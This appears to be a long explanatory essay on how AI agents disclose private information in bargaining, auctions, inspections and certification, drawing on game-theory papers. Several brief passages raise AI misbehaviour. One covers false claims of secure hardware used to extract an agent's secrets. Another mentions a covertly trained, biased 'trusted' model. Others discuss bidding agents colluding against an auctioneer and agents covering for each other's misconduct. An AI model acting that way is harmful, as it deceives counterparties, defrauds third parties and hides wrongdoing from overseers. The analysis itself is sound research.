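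Suppose the agent can prove its strength and nothing else. A strong agent proves its strength, gets an offer of 0.6 and accepts. The inspector infers that a silent agent is weak and offers it 0.2, which it also accepts, so there is no war. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that a strong agent would prefer to prove its strength. With a take-it-or-leave-it offer, however, it only breaks even, because it gets 0.6 whether or not it discloses. An offer even slightly above 0.6 would give it a reason to disclose.

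The agent also has a weak point, which could be in either of two places. If the inspector launches a surprise attack and hits the weak point, it gains 0.14 and the agent loses 0.15. If it attacks the other place, the inspector loses 0.2. Guessing would lose the inspector 0.03 on average, so it doesn't attack unless it learns more about where the weak point is. But the agent can prove its strength only by letting the inspector tour its bases, and the tour also shows where the weak point is.

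A strong agent that allows the tour gets 0.6 from the offer but loses 0.15 in the attack, which leaves it with 0.45, so it refuses. A weak agent also refuses, because allowing the tour would leave it with 0.05 instead of 0.2. Since both refuse, the inspector learns nothing from a refusal, so it still offers 0.2 and the strong agent still fights. An ordinary promise not to attack wouldn't help, because the agent knows the attack would be worth 0.14 to the inspector after the tour.

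### Why code and weights may come as a package

The country faces *all-or-nothing disclosure*, meaning it can reveal either everything about itself or nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could face the same problem if disclosure means sharing source code, or all the parameters of a neural network without cleanly separated modules.

The selling agent's instructions, for example, might include both a rule never to cancel an accepted order and the lowest price the agent may accept. The agent could black out the price before showing the instructions to the buyer, but the buyer would then have to trust that the hidden text doesn't contain an exception to the cancellation rule.

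Model weights may be impossible to redact, because the same numbers contribute to many behaviours. A buyer that can run the seller's model to count how often it breaks contracts can also run it to find the lowest price it will accept. If the seller usually gets $1,000 for an order but would settle for $800, opening its weights could cost it $200 on every later order. Even a very reliable seller might therefore refuse, so the buyer shouldn't conclude much from a refusal.

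DiGiovanni and Clifton point to a similar case from Okuno-Fujiwara and colleagues, in which a firm has a secret technology that gives it an advantage over competitors. Because the firm won't reveal the technology, its other private information stays hidden as well.

### Showing only part

If the country could show its strength without showing its weak point, perhaps by parading its army on neutral ground, the usual unraveling would return. The inspector can make an acceptable offer without knowing where the weak point is, and the agent has nothing to gain by lying about it. For the selling agent, partial disclosure might mean proving how often it cancels orders without revealing anything about its prices.

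Proving only selected facts also has drawbacks, because the other side may not know which facts to ask about. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline. The proof is sound, but the product is an elephant, and the buyer never thought to ask whether it drinks 40 gallons of water a day. An inspector that asks only about cancelled orders could likewise miss an agent that never cancels but ships defective parts.

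The proven fact itself may also be useful to rivals. Stephenson and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, where merely confirming that a controlled chain reaction had worked would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. An AI developer that proves its agent can do a difficult task also tells its competitors that the task can be done.

Partial disclosure can fail even when the agent has no weak point to protect. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village lies along the left and bottom edges of a square map, and the ground rises away from both edges. The height of any point is its distance from the nearer edge. The village's army is camped somewhere on the slope, and the higher it is, the stronger it is. If negotiations fail, the inspector drops paratroopers as close as possible to where it expects the army to be, while the village wants them to land as high up as possible.

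Two possible camps, at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), are both at height 0.1. An inspector that thinks they are equally likely does best to aim halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5), which is at height 0.5. The village is therefore better off staying silent whichever camp its army is in. The standard proof of unraveling relies on every silent group having a member that is undervalued, but here the inspector's response to the group is better for each member than its response to that member alone. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, only armies above a height of about 0.38 reveal their position. The other 62 percent stay silent and end up fighting.

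### Disclosure on conditions

An agent that can't reveal its strength without also revealing its weak point could still disclose both under an agreement that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose. The inspector binds itself to leave the weak point alone and to offer the agent a share equal to the agent's chance of winning, which is 0.7 if the agent is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. The agent then has no reason to hide anything, and the countries avoid war. The agent must also prove its strength, because if it only had to state it, a weak agent would claim to be strong and collect 0.7.

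In the published version of their paper, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give a general model of such agreements, using the devices described earlier, which read one another and decide who may learn their owners' types. Each player submits a device without seeing the others. The device also chooses an action for its owner, based on what the other devices have disclosed.

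If each device waits for the other to disclose first, neither will ever disclose. The devices in the main theorem avoid this circularity by checking whether the other devices are exactly the expected ones. If they are, each device discloses its owner's type and plays its part in an agreed plan. If a player has submitted something else, the other devices disclose nothing to that player and punish that player.

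With devices like these, a very wide range of outcomes can be an equilibrium. Economists call a result of this kind a *folk theorem*. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **It is feasible.** Some joint plan produces these payoffs. The plan may depend on everyone's type and on a random signal that all players can see.
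- **It is no worse than punishment.** Each player, once it knows its type, expects at least as much as it could get if the others did their worst to it without disclosing their types to it.

The agreement in the bargaining example is feasible, since the countries can divide the territory. For the other condition, the worst the agent can do to the inspector is refuse every offer and fight, which leaves the inspector with 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. The worst the inspector can do to the agent is offer nothing and attack one of the two places at random, which leaves a strong agent with an expected 0.525 and a weak one with 0.125. The agreement gives the inspector 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, a strong agent 0.7 and a weak one 0.3. These payoffs are all higher, so nobody gains by submitting a different device.

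The agent must be able to punish without disclosing. If its device opened the bases before checking whether the inspector was cooperating, the inspector could submit a different device, find the weak point and attack it. Even if the agent responded by fighting, the inspector would get 0.44 + 0.14 = 0.58, which is more than the agreement offers. DiGiovanni and Clifton make this criticism of an earlier design by Peters and Szentes, whose devices disclose unconditionally. With more than two players, those that keep to the agreement still disclose to one another, because they may need the information to coordinate the punishment.

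Conditional disclosure can also help players at the expense of somebody outside the game. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider an auction in which two firms pay their bids whether they win or lose. Each firm privately knows how much it values the good, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and each bids half the square of its value. A firm with a value of 0.8 bids 0.32, wins 80 percent of the time, and gains 0.32 on average. With conditional devices, the firms could compare values and let the one with the higher value win with a bid of 0.01, while the other bids nothing. The same firm would then gain about 0.63 on average. If the bids are an auctioneer's income, two AI bidding agents that did this would be colluding.

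### A program that discloses only to cooperators

Exact matching is as brittle here as in Tennenholtz's example, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe ε-GroundedFairSIRBot ("SIR" stands for strategic information revelation). It extends the simulating program described earlier, which usually copies what its counterpart does in a simulation but occasionally cooperates without checking. Here, cooperating means disclosing one's type and playing one's part in the agreed plan.

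The program can be asked for either an action or a list of players to disclose to. To answer, it simulates the other programs, which in turn simulate it. Each level of simulation has its own random number between 0 and 1, which all the programs share. A program can read the numbers for its own level and the next one, but not how deep the simulation is. If it could read the depth, a dishonest program could cooperate only when simulated. ε is a small probability.

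| Lines | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Goes on to line 2 if it has to choose an action, and otherwise skips to line 18 |
| 2 | Skips to line 13 if the next level's random number is below ε |
| 3–5 | Simulates the others' disclosure decisions, and skips to line 12 unless all of them disclose |
| 6–7 | Plays its part in the plan without further checks if its own level's number is below ε |
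| 8–11 | Otherwise simulates the others' actions, and plays its part if all of them do |
| 12 | Punishes if it has not yet chosen an action |
| 13–14 | Simulates the others' disclosure decisions, but cuts off any program that calls another program |
| 15–17 | Plays its part if all the others disclose, and otherwise punishes |
| 18–19 | Begins the disclosure decision with a list that contains nobody |
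| 20–21 | Discloses to everyone if its own level's number is below ε |
| 22–24 | Otherwise simulates the others' disclosure decisions and actions |
| 25–26 | Discloses to everyone if all the others disclose and play their parts |
| 27–29 | Otherwise adds each player that discloses to it, provided that player also punishes or the next level's number is below ε |
| 30 | Returns the list |

Two copies of the program may simulate each other through many levels. Eventually the random numbers at two successive levels both fall below ε, and both copies disclose and cooperate without waiting for a deeper simulation. The copies one level up respond by cooperating too, and so on back to the top.

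A dishonest program can exploit the moments when its counterpart cooperates without checking. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that no player can gain more than u × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by switching to another program, where u is the highest payoff in the game. This limit is 23 percent of u when ε is 0.1, which is too high to be reassuring, but only 2 percent when ε is 0.01.

But a smaller ε makes the simulations much longer. Two copies go about 100 levels deep on average if ε is 0.1, and about 10,000 if it is 0.01. Most calls trigger two more, so the number of calls roughly doubles at each level unless the programs can reuse earlier results. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the process ends, but not that it ends in a reasonable time. The program also occasionally punishes one that would have cooperated, because it cuts off other programs at line 14.

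They believe that neural networks could learn the decisions now written into the program, though they leave open how. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its weights, so two agents trained by different companies might fail to recognise each other's commitments unless their developers had worked together.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a peaceful agreement can be an equilibrium, but so can war. In the original outcome, the inspector offers 0.2 and a strong agent fights. This outcome is feasible and gives everyone more than the punishment payoff, so a pair of matching devices could support it too.

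There are also many peaceful agreements, which differ in what each side gets:

| Outcome | Strong agent | Weak agent | Inspector, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Agent's share equals its chance of winning | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Agent's share is 0.05 less than that | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Agent's share is 0.10 less than that chance | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

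Under the agreement that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose, the inspector gets 0.54, slightly less than the 0.56 it would get with no disclosure, so it would be better off if conditional disclosure didn't exist. In their model, the inspector can't just opt out, because the agent's device would treat that as a deviation and fight, leaving the inspector with 0.44.

That threat works only if it binds the agent. A weak agent would rather accept an offer of 0.25 than fight for 0.2. If it could see the inspector's commitment before choosing a device, it would choose one that accepts the offer. The model rules this out by having both sides submit their devices at the same time.

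Two sides that both want peace could still end up at war. Suppose the agent submits a device that demands its full chance of winning, and the inspector submits one that offers 0.05 less. The devices don't match, so both sides punish and war is certain, even if the agent is weak. Without the devices, the probability of war was only 40 percent. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise that several agreements may seem fair, and that agents will have to coordinate on one or be flexible about which they accept. How the parties are likely to divide the gains depends on bargaining power, which the theorem doesn't address.

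### Copies that inspect and report

A more basic problem for programs that read each other's code is that the code may contain information its owner wants to disclose only under certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from the code that holds its private information, and sharing only the strategy code. This is again partial disclosure, and it works only for agents whose developers can separate the two.

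They also suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They work out what each agent's device would do and whether it would disclose, then report the results to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. No outside mediator has to make any decisions.

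In the opening case, the buyer's copy could simulate a thousand contracts with the seller's copy and report only whether the seller keeps at least 90 percent of them. The seller's lowest price would never leave the box. This assumes the seller put in a true copy of itself, which is the identity problem again. It also assumes the box doesn't leak and the copies are competent to judge what they read.

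Limiting the report to one word doesn't make it safe. In the bargaining example, the inspector's copy could say "strong" if the weak point is in one place and "weak" if it is in the other, which would tell the inspector where to attack. The agent's copy would therefore need to check how the inspector's copy chooses its answer, not just which answers it is allowed to give.

Both sides could instead rely on a single model as a trusted third party. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes this arrangement under the name "Trusted Capable Model Environments". The parties agree on a model and on the answers it may give, such as "first" or "second". They must be confident that the model keeps nothing after the task, that information can't leave by any other route, and that the model is honest and capable enough to do the job. A model that one party had secretly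 trained to favour its side would meet the first two requirements and still give the wrong answer.

### Agents made to forget

Unlike a person, a program can delete what it has seen. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explores what this makes possible by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories but leaves its user aware of having taken it. In one example, two countries on the brink of war send generals to inspect each other's bases. The generals see everything, negotiate based on what they saw, and then forget it, so neither country can use it in a later attack.

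Deleting what the inspector learned would solve the problem of the weak point, because a strong agent could allow the tour, receive an offer of 0.6, and lose nothing afterwards. A refusal would again suggest a weak army. The inspector would also benefit from being able to forget, since it would expect 0.64 instead of 0.56. Schlegel and Sun observe that the standard unraveling results assume that nobody can take back a disclosure, and say that deletion may change what parties disclose. Deletion seems likely to increase the pressure on AI agents to open up, because they could no longer justify silence by how the inspector might use the information later.

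A similar advantage appears in their example of a shop that sells to the same customer on two days. The customer's value for the product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and stays the same on both days. If the shop remembers the customer, it charges 0.3 on the first day and doubles the price on the second only if he bought. The customer foresees this, so he buys on the first day only if his value is at least 0.6. The shop earns 0.45 in total on average. If it credibly forgets the first day, it can charge 0.5 on both days and earn 0.5 in total on average.

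Schlegel and Sun assume that other players can see that someone has taken the pill. For an AI agent, remote attestation would have to show that the program in a trusted execution environment deletes what it has read. They list several known attacks on such hardware, which extract secrets from the timing of the processor's memory cache, patterns of memory access, or instructions that the processor runs in advance. An inspector that kept a secret copy outside the hardware would still have the information after the program deleted it.

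Stephenson and colleagues apply the idea to the sale of inventions. A buyer won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. In their scheme, the seller and the buyer each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment. The seller's agent reveals the invention to the buyer's agent, and the two negotiate a price. If both accept, the system releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller. Otherwise it deletes everything.

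Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the buyer's investment, and the seller alone could make $500,000 from it. Without protection, the seller discloses nothing and settles for $500,000. In the secure environment, the agents split the extra $500,000 equally, so the buyer pays $750,000 and gains $250,000. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium outcome, provided the agents faithfully serve their owners and the hardware is secure enough for the invention's value.

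To work out how much the hardware can protect, they imagine splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If p is the chance of detecting each provider's breach and C is the penalty, a secret worth ω is safe when

ω ≤ C × k × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

With three providers, a 50 percent chance of detection and a penalty of $1 million, the system protects a secret worth up to $21 million. If the chance of detection is only 10 percent, the limit falls to about $1.1 million. A seller with a more valuable secret would reveal only as much as the system can protect. The weights of a leading AI model could be worth far more than either amount, so a developer might still refuse to put them into it.

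The agents also make mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues limit the damage by giving the buyer's agent a budget cap and letting the seller's agent reject low offers. In one example, inventions are worth at most 1 and the seller receives 60 percent of the value. The budget cap raises the payment error at which the buyer stops gaining on average from 0.4 to 0.6. Stephenson and colleagues assume that these errors don't grow with the invention's complexity, which may be optimistic for something as complicated as another AI agent's code.

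The rule for deleting secrets would also need to change before agents could use it to inspect one another. The system deletes the secret only if the deal fails, because someone who buys an invention has to receive it. A customer who signs a delivery contract doesn't need the seller's code, and the seller would want the system to delete it whether or not the deal goes through.

### Whether today's agents recognise protection

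A protected environment encourages disclosure only if an agent can tell it is in one. A language model cannot directly sense the hardware it runs on, so it must rely on the text and tool results it receives. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, respond to different kinds of evidence about their environment. Each model acted for a seller and answered a buyer's questions about an invention. Another model scored how much the answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

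| Evidence the selling agent received | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that it was not in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| A statement that it was | 0.445 |
| The same statement and a passing attestation | 0.468 |
| The same statement and a failing attestation | 0.091 |

The passing attestation added little to the bare statement on average, but models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64 when the attestation passed, while GPT-4o cut its disclosure by 71 percent. All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed. In an earlier trial by Bottazzi and Park, language models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances with a promise of confidential negotiations than without one.

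The selling agents in the main experiment never ran in secure hardware, and the attestation results were simulated. Bottazzi and Park also assume that an agent discloses more because it feels safer, which may not be true of every model. Still, an unsupported statement raised average disclosure by almost half. A dishonest inspector could exploit this by falsely telling an agent that it is in a protected environment, then keeping everything the agent reveals.

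## Who gains and who loses when agents are pressed to open up?

An inspector that lies about its safeguards gains at the agent's expense, but disclosure also shifts money between agents when everyone is honest. Suppose again that there are five equally common types, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to an inspector who pays what it expects an agent to be worth. If no agent can prove anything, each gets 50. If disclosure is free and every type's worth becomes known, each gets what it is worth. The agents worth 100 and 75 then gain 50 and 25, those worth 0 and 25 lose 50 and 25, and the agent worth 50 gets the same as before. The inspector doesn't gain either, because it pays a fair price on average in both cases.

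### Paying to move money around

Now suppose that disclosure costs an agent 5. All but the worst type still disclose, and the average falls to 46:

| Worth | Income if no agent can disclose | Income if disclosure is free | Income if disclosure costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| 75 | 50 | 75 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 46 |

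Three of the five types, including the agent worth 50, would now be better off if disclosure were impossible. A developer that didn't yet know which type it would get would also prefer a market without disclosure.

The agent worth 25 is the last to disclose. While it and the agent worth 0 are both silent, each gets 12.5. When the agent worth 25 discloses, its income rises to 20, a gain of 7.5, but the agent worth 0 loses 12.5. Together they are 5 worse off, which is the cost of the proof. This waste occurs because the agent worth 25 has no reason to take the other's loss into account.

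This is why Jovanovic thinks markets produce too much disclosure. His remedy, a subsidy for sales without disclosure, would work here. If the government paid every silent agent 8, the agent worth 25 would get 20.5 by staying silent and save the cost of its proof, while the agent worth 50 would still disclose.

The result can reverse if the inspector uses the information to avoid bad deals. Suppose a company has to spend 30 to connect an agent to its systems, so it pays an agent its expected worth minus 30. Hiring an agent worth 0 or 25 therefore loses money. If no agent can disclose, the company hires them all and pays each 20. If they can disclose at a cost of 5, the agents worth 50, 75 and 100 do so and keep 15, 40 and 65, while the company turns away the other two. The average income rises from 20 to 24, because avoiding the two bad deals saves 35 and the three disclosures cost only 15.

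If the connection cost were 10, the company would save only 10 by turning away the worst type, while the other four types would spend a total of 20 on proofs. Average income would fall from 40 to 38. Shavell's distinction between mere foreknowledge and useful information is therefore partly a matter of degree. Costly inspection is more likely to be worthwhile for an agent that will control a company's bank account than for one that orders its stationery.

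Disclosure can also reward developers for building better agents. Suppose a developer could spend 15 to turn an agent worth 50 into one worth 75. If it can't prove the improvement, buyers keep paying the average and the developer loses 15. If it can, they pay 25 more. The table leaves out this benefit because its five types are fixed.

### When the inspector sets the terms

In these examples the inspector pays the agent's full expected worth, as it would have to if several inspectors competed for the agent. A single inspector that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer has to pay only the least the agent will accept. In the dispute between two countries, a strong country that proved its strength got exactly what it could expect from a war.

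A shopping agent that buys goods for its owner has the same problem. The type is the highest price the owner would pay, and the inspector is the shop. If the agent proves that its owner would pay up to $80, the shop charges $80, and the owner gains nothing from the purchase.

Ali and colleagues study such cases in *From Design to Disclosure*, using three assumptions:

- **Exact proof never helps.** Whatever the inspector believes, the agent does at least as well as it would if the inspector knew its exact type.
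- **Every statement has a worst case type.** As in the work of Hagenbach and colleagues, no other type that could make the statement would gain by passing for that type.
- **Small changes have small effects.** Types vary continuously, and a slight change in the inspector's belief can always make its best response nearly unique, without moving it far from the original one.

The first assumption departs from the models of Grossman and Milgrom, in which at least one member of any mixed group would rather be known. It can hold even when no money changes hands. Suppose two agents are negotiating the length of a contract, and one prefers six months. If it proves this, the other can demand twelve months, which is no further from six than the zero months of having no contract.

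In *information design*, a hypothetical outsider knows the agent's type and commits to a rule for what the inspector learns. The main result is that for any average payoffs the outsider could achieve, voluntary disclosure has an equilibrium with average payoffs arbitrarily close to them.

To construct such an equilibrium, Ali and colleagues divide the types into groups, and each agent proves only that it belongs to its group. If an agent makes any other statement, the inspector assumes the worst-case type for that statement, so the agent gains nothing by making it. The outsider can assign identical agents to different groups at random, but agents can't do this themselves because they would all pick the group with the better price. If types vary continuously, though, a fine enough division can put nearly identical agents in different groups, which has almost the same effect.

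Suppose owners' spending limits are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and the goods cost the shop nothing. Without disclosure, the shop does best to charge $50, which earns it $25 per customer on average and gives owners an average gain of $12.50. If shopping agents can prove any true statement about their owners' limits, owners gain nothing in some equilibria and almost $25 on average in others. The shop, which is the inspector here, earns at least $25 in all of them, so the agents' ability to disclose can leave owners worse off but not the shop.

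In the worst equilibrium for owners, every agent proves its exact limit, because the shop would charge a silent agent $100. The owners would be better off if their agents had no evidence to show. However, complete silence is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict that the worst one will occur. Assuming that agents get a tiny bonus for telling the whole truth rules out equilibria in which some worthwhile sales fail, but it doesn't determine who gets the gains.

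More bargaining power doesn't make it attractive for an agent to prove its exact limit. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the shop or the agent names the price. An agent that has proved its limit is $80 gains $80 when it names the price and nothing when the shop does, an average of $40. If all agents stay silent and the shop charges $50 when it names the price, the same agent gains either $80 or $30, an average of $55.

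The equivalence with information design can fail if there are only a few types. Suppose half of all owners would pay $100 and the other half $40. Without disclosure the shop charges $100, so owners gain nothing. An outsider could group all the $40 agents with two thirds of the $100 agents. The shop would be willing to charge that group $40, and owners would gain $20 on average. But with voluntary disclosure, every $100 agent would make whatever statement earned the $40 price, and the shop would go back to charging $100. Ali and colleagues show that the equivalence roughly holds for a finite number of types if each is rare enough. Shopping agents might not meet this condition if many owners keep the same default spending limit.

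### Proving only part, and playing sellers against each other

How much owners can gain depends on what their agents can prove. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019) study the same kind of shop and first assume that a consumer can prove either her exact limit or nothing. No consumer is then better off than without disclosure, in any equilibrium. A consumer whose limit is above the price charged to silent customers will stay silent, because the shop would charge her full limit if she proved it. The silent group therefore includes everyone above that price, and the shop never does better by charging such a group less than $50.

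Consumers do better if they can prove that their limit lies in a certain range. In one equilibrium, consumers with limits above $50 prove that their limit is between $50 and $100, those with limits between $25 and $50 prove that theirs is in that range, and so on, with each range half as wide as the last. The shop charges the lowest limit in each range and sells to everyone. A consumer with a $40 limit, who would have bought nothing at $50, now pays $25. Nobody loses, and consumers' average gain rises from $12.50 to $16.67 while the shop's average income per consumer rises from $25 to $33.33.

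This arrangement doesn't unravel, because a consumer at the bottom of a range has no reason to leave it. Someone with a limit just above $50 pays $50 in the top group but would pay slightly more if she proved her exact limit. Consumers higher in the range would like to join a cheaper group but can't truthfully claim to belong to it.

Combining the results of the two papers gives these averages for the same shop:

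| What a shopping agent can prove | Owner's gain in the worst equilibrium | Owner's gain in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| The exact limit or nothing | $0 | $12.50 |
| Any range that contains the limit | $0 | $16.67 |
| Any true statement about the limit | $0 | Almost $25 |

The last row allows statements such as "the limit is either between $20 and $30 or above $90", which no single range can express. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the limit in an agent's instructions is within a given range without revealing the limit. But the owner may have written in a lower limit than he would pay, so a shop might not treat even a perfect proof as good evidence of the most he would pay.

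Competition helps consumers more, even when they can only reveal everything or nothing. An example from Ali, Lewis and Vasserman can be pictured as two suppliers at opposite ends of a two-mile road. Consumers are spread evenly along the road and pay $1 a mile for transport, and the goods cost the suppliers nothing. If the suppliers don't know where a consumer is, each charges $2.

Now suppose a purchasing agent can prove its location to one supplier without proving it to the other. An agent within half a mile of one supplier proves its location only to the farther one, which cuts its price to zero to try to win the order. The nearer supplier infers from the agent's silence that it is close by, but it charges only $1 because it has to compete with the other's offer. An agent 0.2 miles away then pays $1.20 including transport, instead of $2.20. Agents nearer the middle prove their location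 to both suppliers. An agent 0.8 miles from the nearer supplier pays it 40 cents, or $1.20 with transport, instead of $2.80.

The average price falls from $2 to 75 cents. The suppliers know more about their customers but earn less, the opposite of what happens with a single shop. Much of the benefit depends on agents being able to choose who sees the evidence. The agent 0.2 miles away would pay $1.80 instead of $1.20 if both suppliers knew its location. A public register of AI agents' records could therefore make some agents pay more than they would under private disclosure.

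These good outcomes are not guaranteed either, because each setting has several equilibria. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman suggest that intermediaries could coordinate what consumers share. A marketplace for AI agents might do this by offering a standard set of ranges to prove.

### What certifiers can take

An agent that can't prove a fact by itself may need a certifier, such as an independent auditor, which can charge for the proof. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 1999 result by Alessandro Lizzeri. In his model, a seller knows what his product is worth, everyone can see whether he has had it tested, and he must publish the result if he has. A certifier with no competitors can take the entire gain with a test that reveals almost nothing.

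In the example with five types, suppose the certificate shows only that an agent took the test, and buyers assume that an untested agent is worth nothing. If every type takes the test, a certified agent is worth 50 on average, so the certifier can charge just under 50 and even the agent worth 0 will pay. With an exact test, weak agents would not pay to reveal their worth. The certifier could earn at most an average of 22.5 per agent, by charging 37.5 and selling to the top three types. The uninformative test earns more than twice as much, although buyers learn nothing new from it.

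Haghpanah and colleagues ask what a certifier can earn if the seller doesn't know his product's worth before the test and can hide the result. The certifier chooses the test and charges one fee to run it and another for the right to publish the result. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller skipped the test or got a bad result.

In the main example used by Haghpanah and colleagues, which applies equally to an AI agent, a product is worth either $0 or $100 with equal probability. Without a test, it sells for $50. The certifier would most like to offer an exact test for an upfront fee of nearly $50. Developers would pay that fee if buyers assumed that any agent without a disclosed test result was worthless. But if buyers expect nobody to take the test, they pay $50 for an agent without a result, and no developer needs the test. Haghpanah and colleagues therefore look for the highest income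 the certifier is guaranteed in every equilibrium.

Suppose the exact test is free and publishing the result costs slightly less than $50. If buyers paid $50 for a silent agent, a developer could take the test and, if the result was $100, publish it and keep slightly more than $50. So developers can't all stay away from the certifier. Those with a good result publish it, buyers conclude that silent agents are worthless, and the certifier earns almost $25 per agent.

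The certifier can earn more by making the test less precise. It gives a score of 75 to one in three good agents and one in nine worthless ones, so an agent with that score is worth $75 on average. The remaining good agents score 100 and the remaining worthless ones score 0. More developers now have a score worth publishing, and the certifier's income rises to $27.80. If it gave more agents a 75, an equilibrium would appear in which developers hid that score, because agents with no published score would be worth enough on average that the gain from publishing a 75 would be less than the fee.

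The most profitable test for the certifier gives every good agent, and about 26 percent of worthless ones, a score that can fall anywhere between 50 and 100. The certifier earns about $31.60 per agent, or 63 percent of the $50 that developers would keep if there were no certifier. About a fifth of the agents with a published score are worthless. Buyers don't lose on average, because prices allow for this, but the service only moves money from developers to the certifier.

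Haghpanah and colleagues conclude that a profitable certification industry is not in itself evidence that certification helps the people in the market. By the same reasoning, high demand for audits of AI agents wouldn't show that the audits are useful. An auditor that charges little to test agents, charges a lot for the right to publish the results, and gives vague scores would resemble the certifier in their model. Its audits could still be worth the money if they prevented bad deals, a benefit the researchers deliberately leave out of the model.

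Publishing a list of every agent that an auditor has tested would protect developers in the model of Haghpanah and colleagues, because a developer could show that it had skipped the test and still sell its agent for $50. In Lizzeri's model, the certifier takes everything even though buyers can see who has taken the test. Unlike the developers in the first model, Lizzeri's sellers already know what their products are worth, so buyers have reason to be suspicious of one that avoids the test. AI developers usually know something about their agents, so a public list would probably protect them only in part.

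Giving agents a cheap way to prove facts directly would limit the auditor's power more reliably. If the agent worth 100 could prove its worth for 5, it would keep 95, so it would not pay nearly 50 for a certificate that brings in only 50.

### Agents that cannot disclose

Some agents can't open their records, perhaps because their customers' contracts forbid it. If inspectors can't tell these agents from ones that are hiding something, the inspectors pay both groups the same. Suppose one in five agents of every type can't disclose, and disclosure is free for the rest. Agents worth 50 or more disclose if they can, and those worth 0 or 25 stay silent. The inspectors then pay 26.9 for a silent agent, by the earlier reasoning about agents with nothing to show.

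Agents that can't disclose are worth 50 on average, just like the others, but they get only 26.9 when others disclose, an average loss of 23.1. Agents that can disclose get 55.8 on average, and their gain of 5.8 comes entirely from the agents that can't. An excellent agent with a confidentiality clause gets the same 26.9 as a worthless agent that claims to have one. If agents could prove they were unable to disclose, they would get 50 again, so a standard way to verify confidentiality clauses could matter as much to them as better logs.

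Privacy laws that rely on consent offer limited protection if firms can charge more to everyone who refuses. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires firms to get consumers' consent before they collect personal data. A choice between consenting to all tracking or none also resembles all-or-nothing disclosure, which Ali, Lewis and Vasserman find can't help a consumer who faces a single shop.

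A ban on using the information offers stronger protection. In 2008 the United States Congress prohibited health insurers from basing their contracts on genetic test results. Under such a rule, an insurer can't charge people more for a bad result, so it can't charge them more for withholding their results either. Similarly, if a rule stopped inspectors from using AI agents' customer records, agents that had to keep those records confidential would no longer be at a disadvantage.

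Bans also have drawbacks. If inspectors couldn't use any evidence, all five types would get 50 again, and in the example with a connection cost of 30, the company would go back to hiring agents that weren't worth it. When Ali and colleagues apply their model to insurance, they find that disclosure can bring customers large gains if they can prove statements such as "my test is one of these results". It can also trap them in an equilibrium where they have to reveal everything. Whether a ban helps therefore depends on which equilibrium would occur without it.

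Disclosure by one party can also reveal facts about others. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman mention several papers in which one consumer's data helps firms make predictions about other consumers. Each consumer ignores this effect, so together they share too much data. The effect could be much stronger among AI agents that are copies of one another. If one firm lets a supplier run a copy of its purchasing agent, the supplier may learn how every other firm that uses the same model and instructions will bargain. The disclosure would then harm those firms too, though they had no say in it.

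### People outside the deal

Two agents that open up to each other can both gain at a third party's expense. In the auction described earlier, the auctioneer's average income fell from 0.33 to 0.01 when the two firms' bidding agents compared values. Either way, the good went to the firm that valued it more, so everything the two firms gained came from the auctioneer.

Duclaux and colleagues measure how much two programs must know about each other before they cooperate in this way. They use a prisoner's dilemma in which each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. Cooperation here stands for two AI agents covering for each other when they should report each other's misconduct.

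The paper defines eight programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, and the others respond to what they can predict about their opponent. One of these, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. When it meets a copy of itself, each copy's proof seems to depend on the other's, but a theorem in mathematical logic shows that both will find a proof, and therefore cooperate, if they can search through long enough proofs.

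When a signal only partly identifies the opponent, a program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it knew who they were. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, called its caution. Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. They find all the equilibria for each level of transparency. They also simulate populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common.

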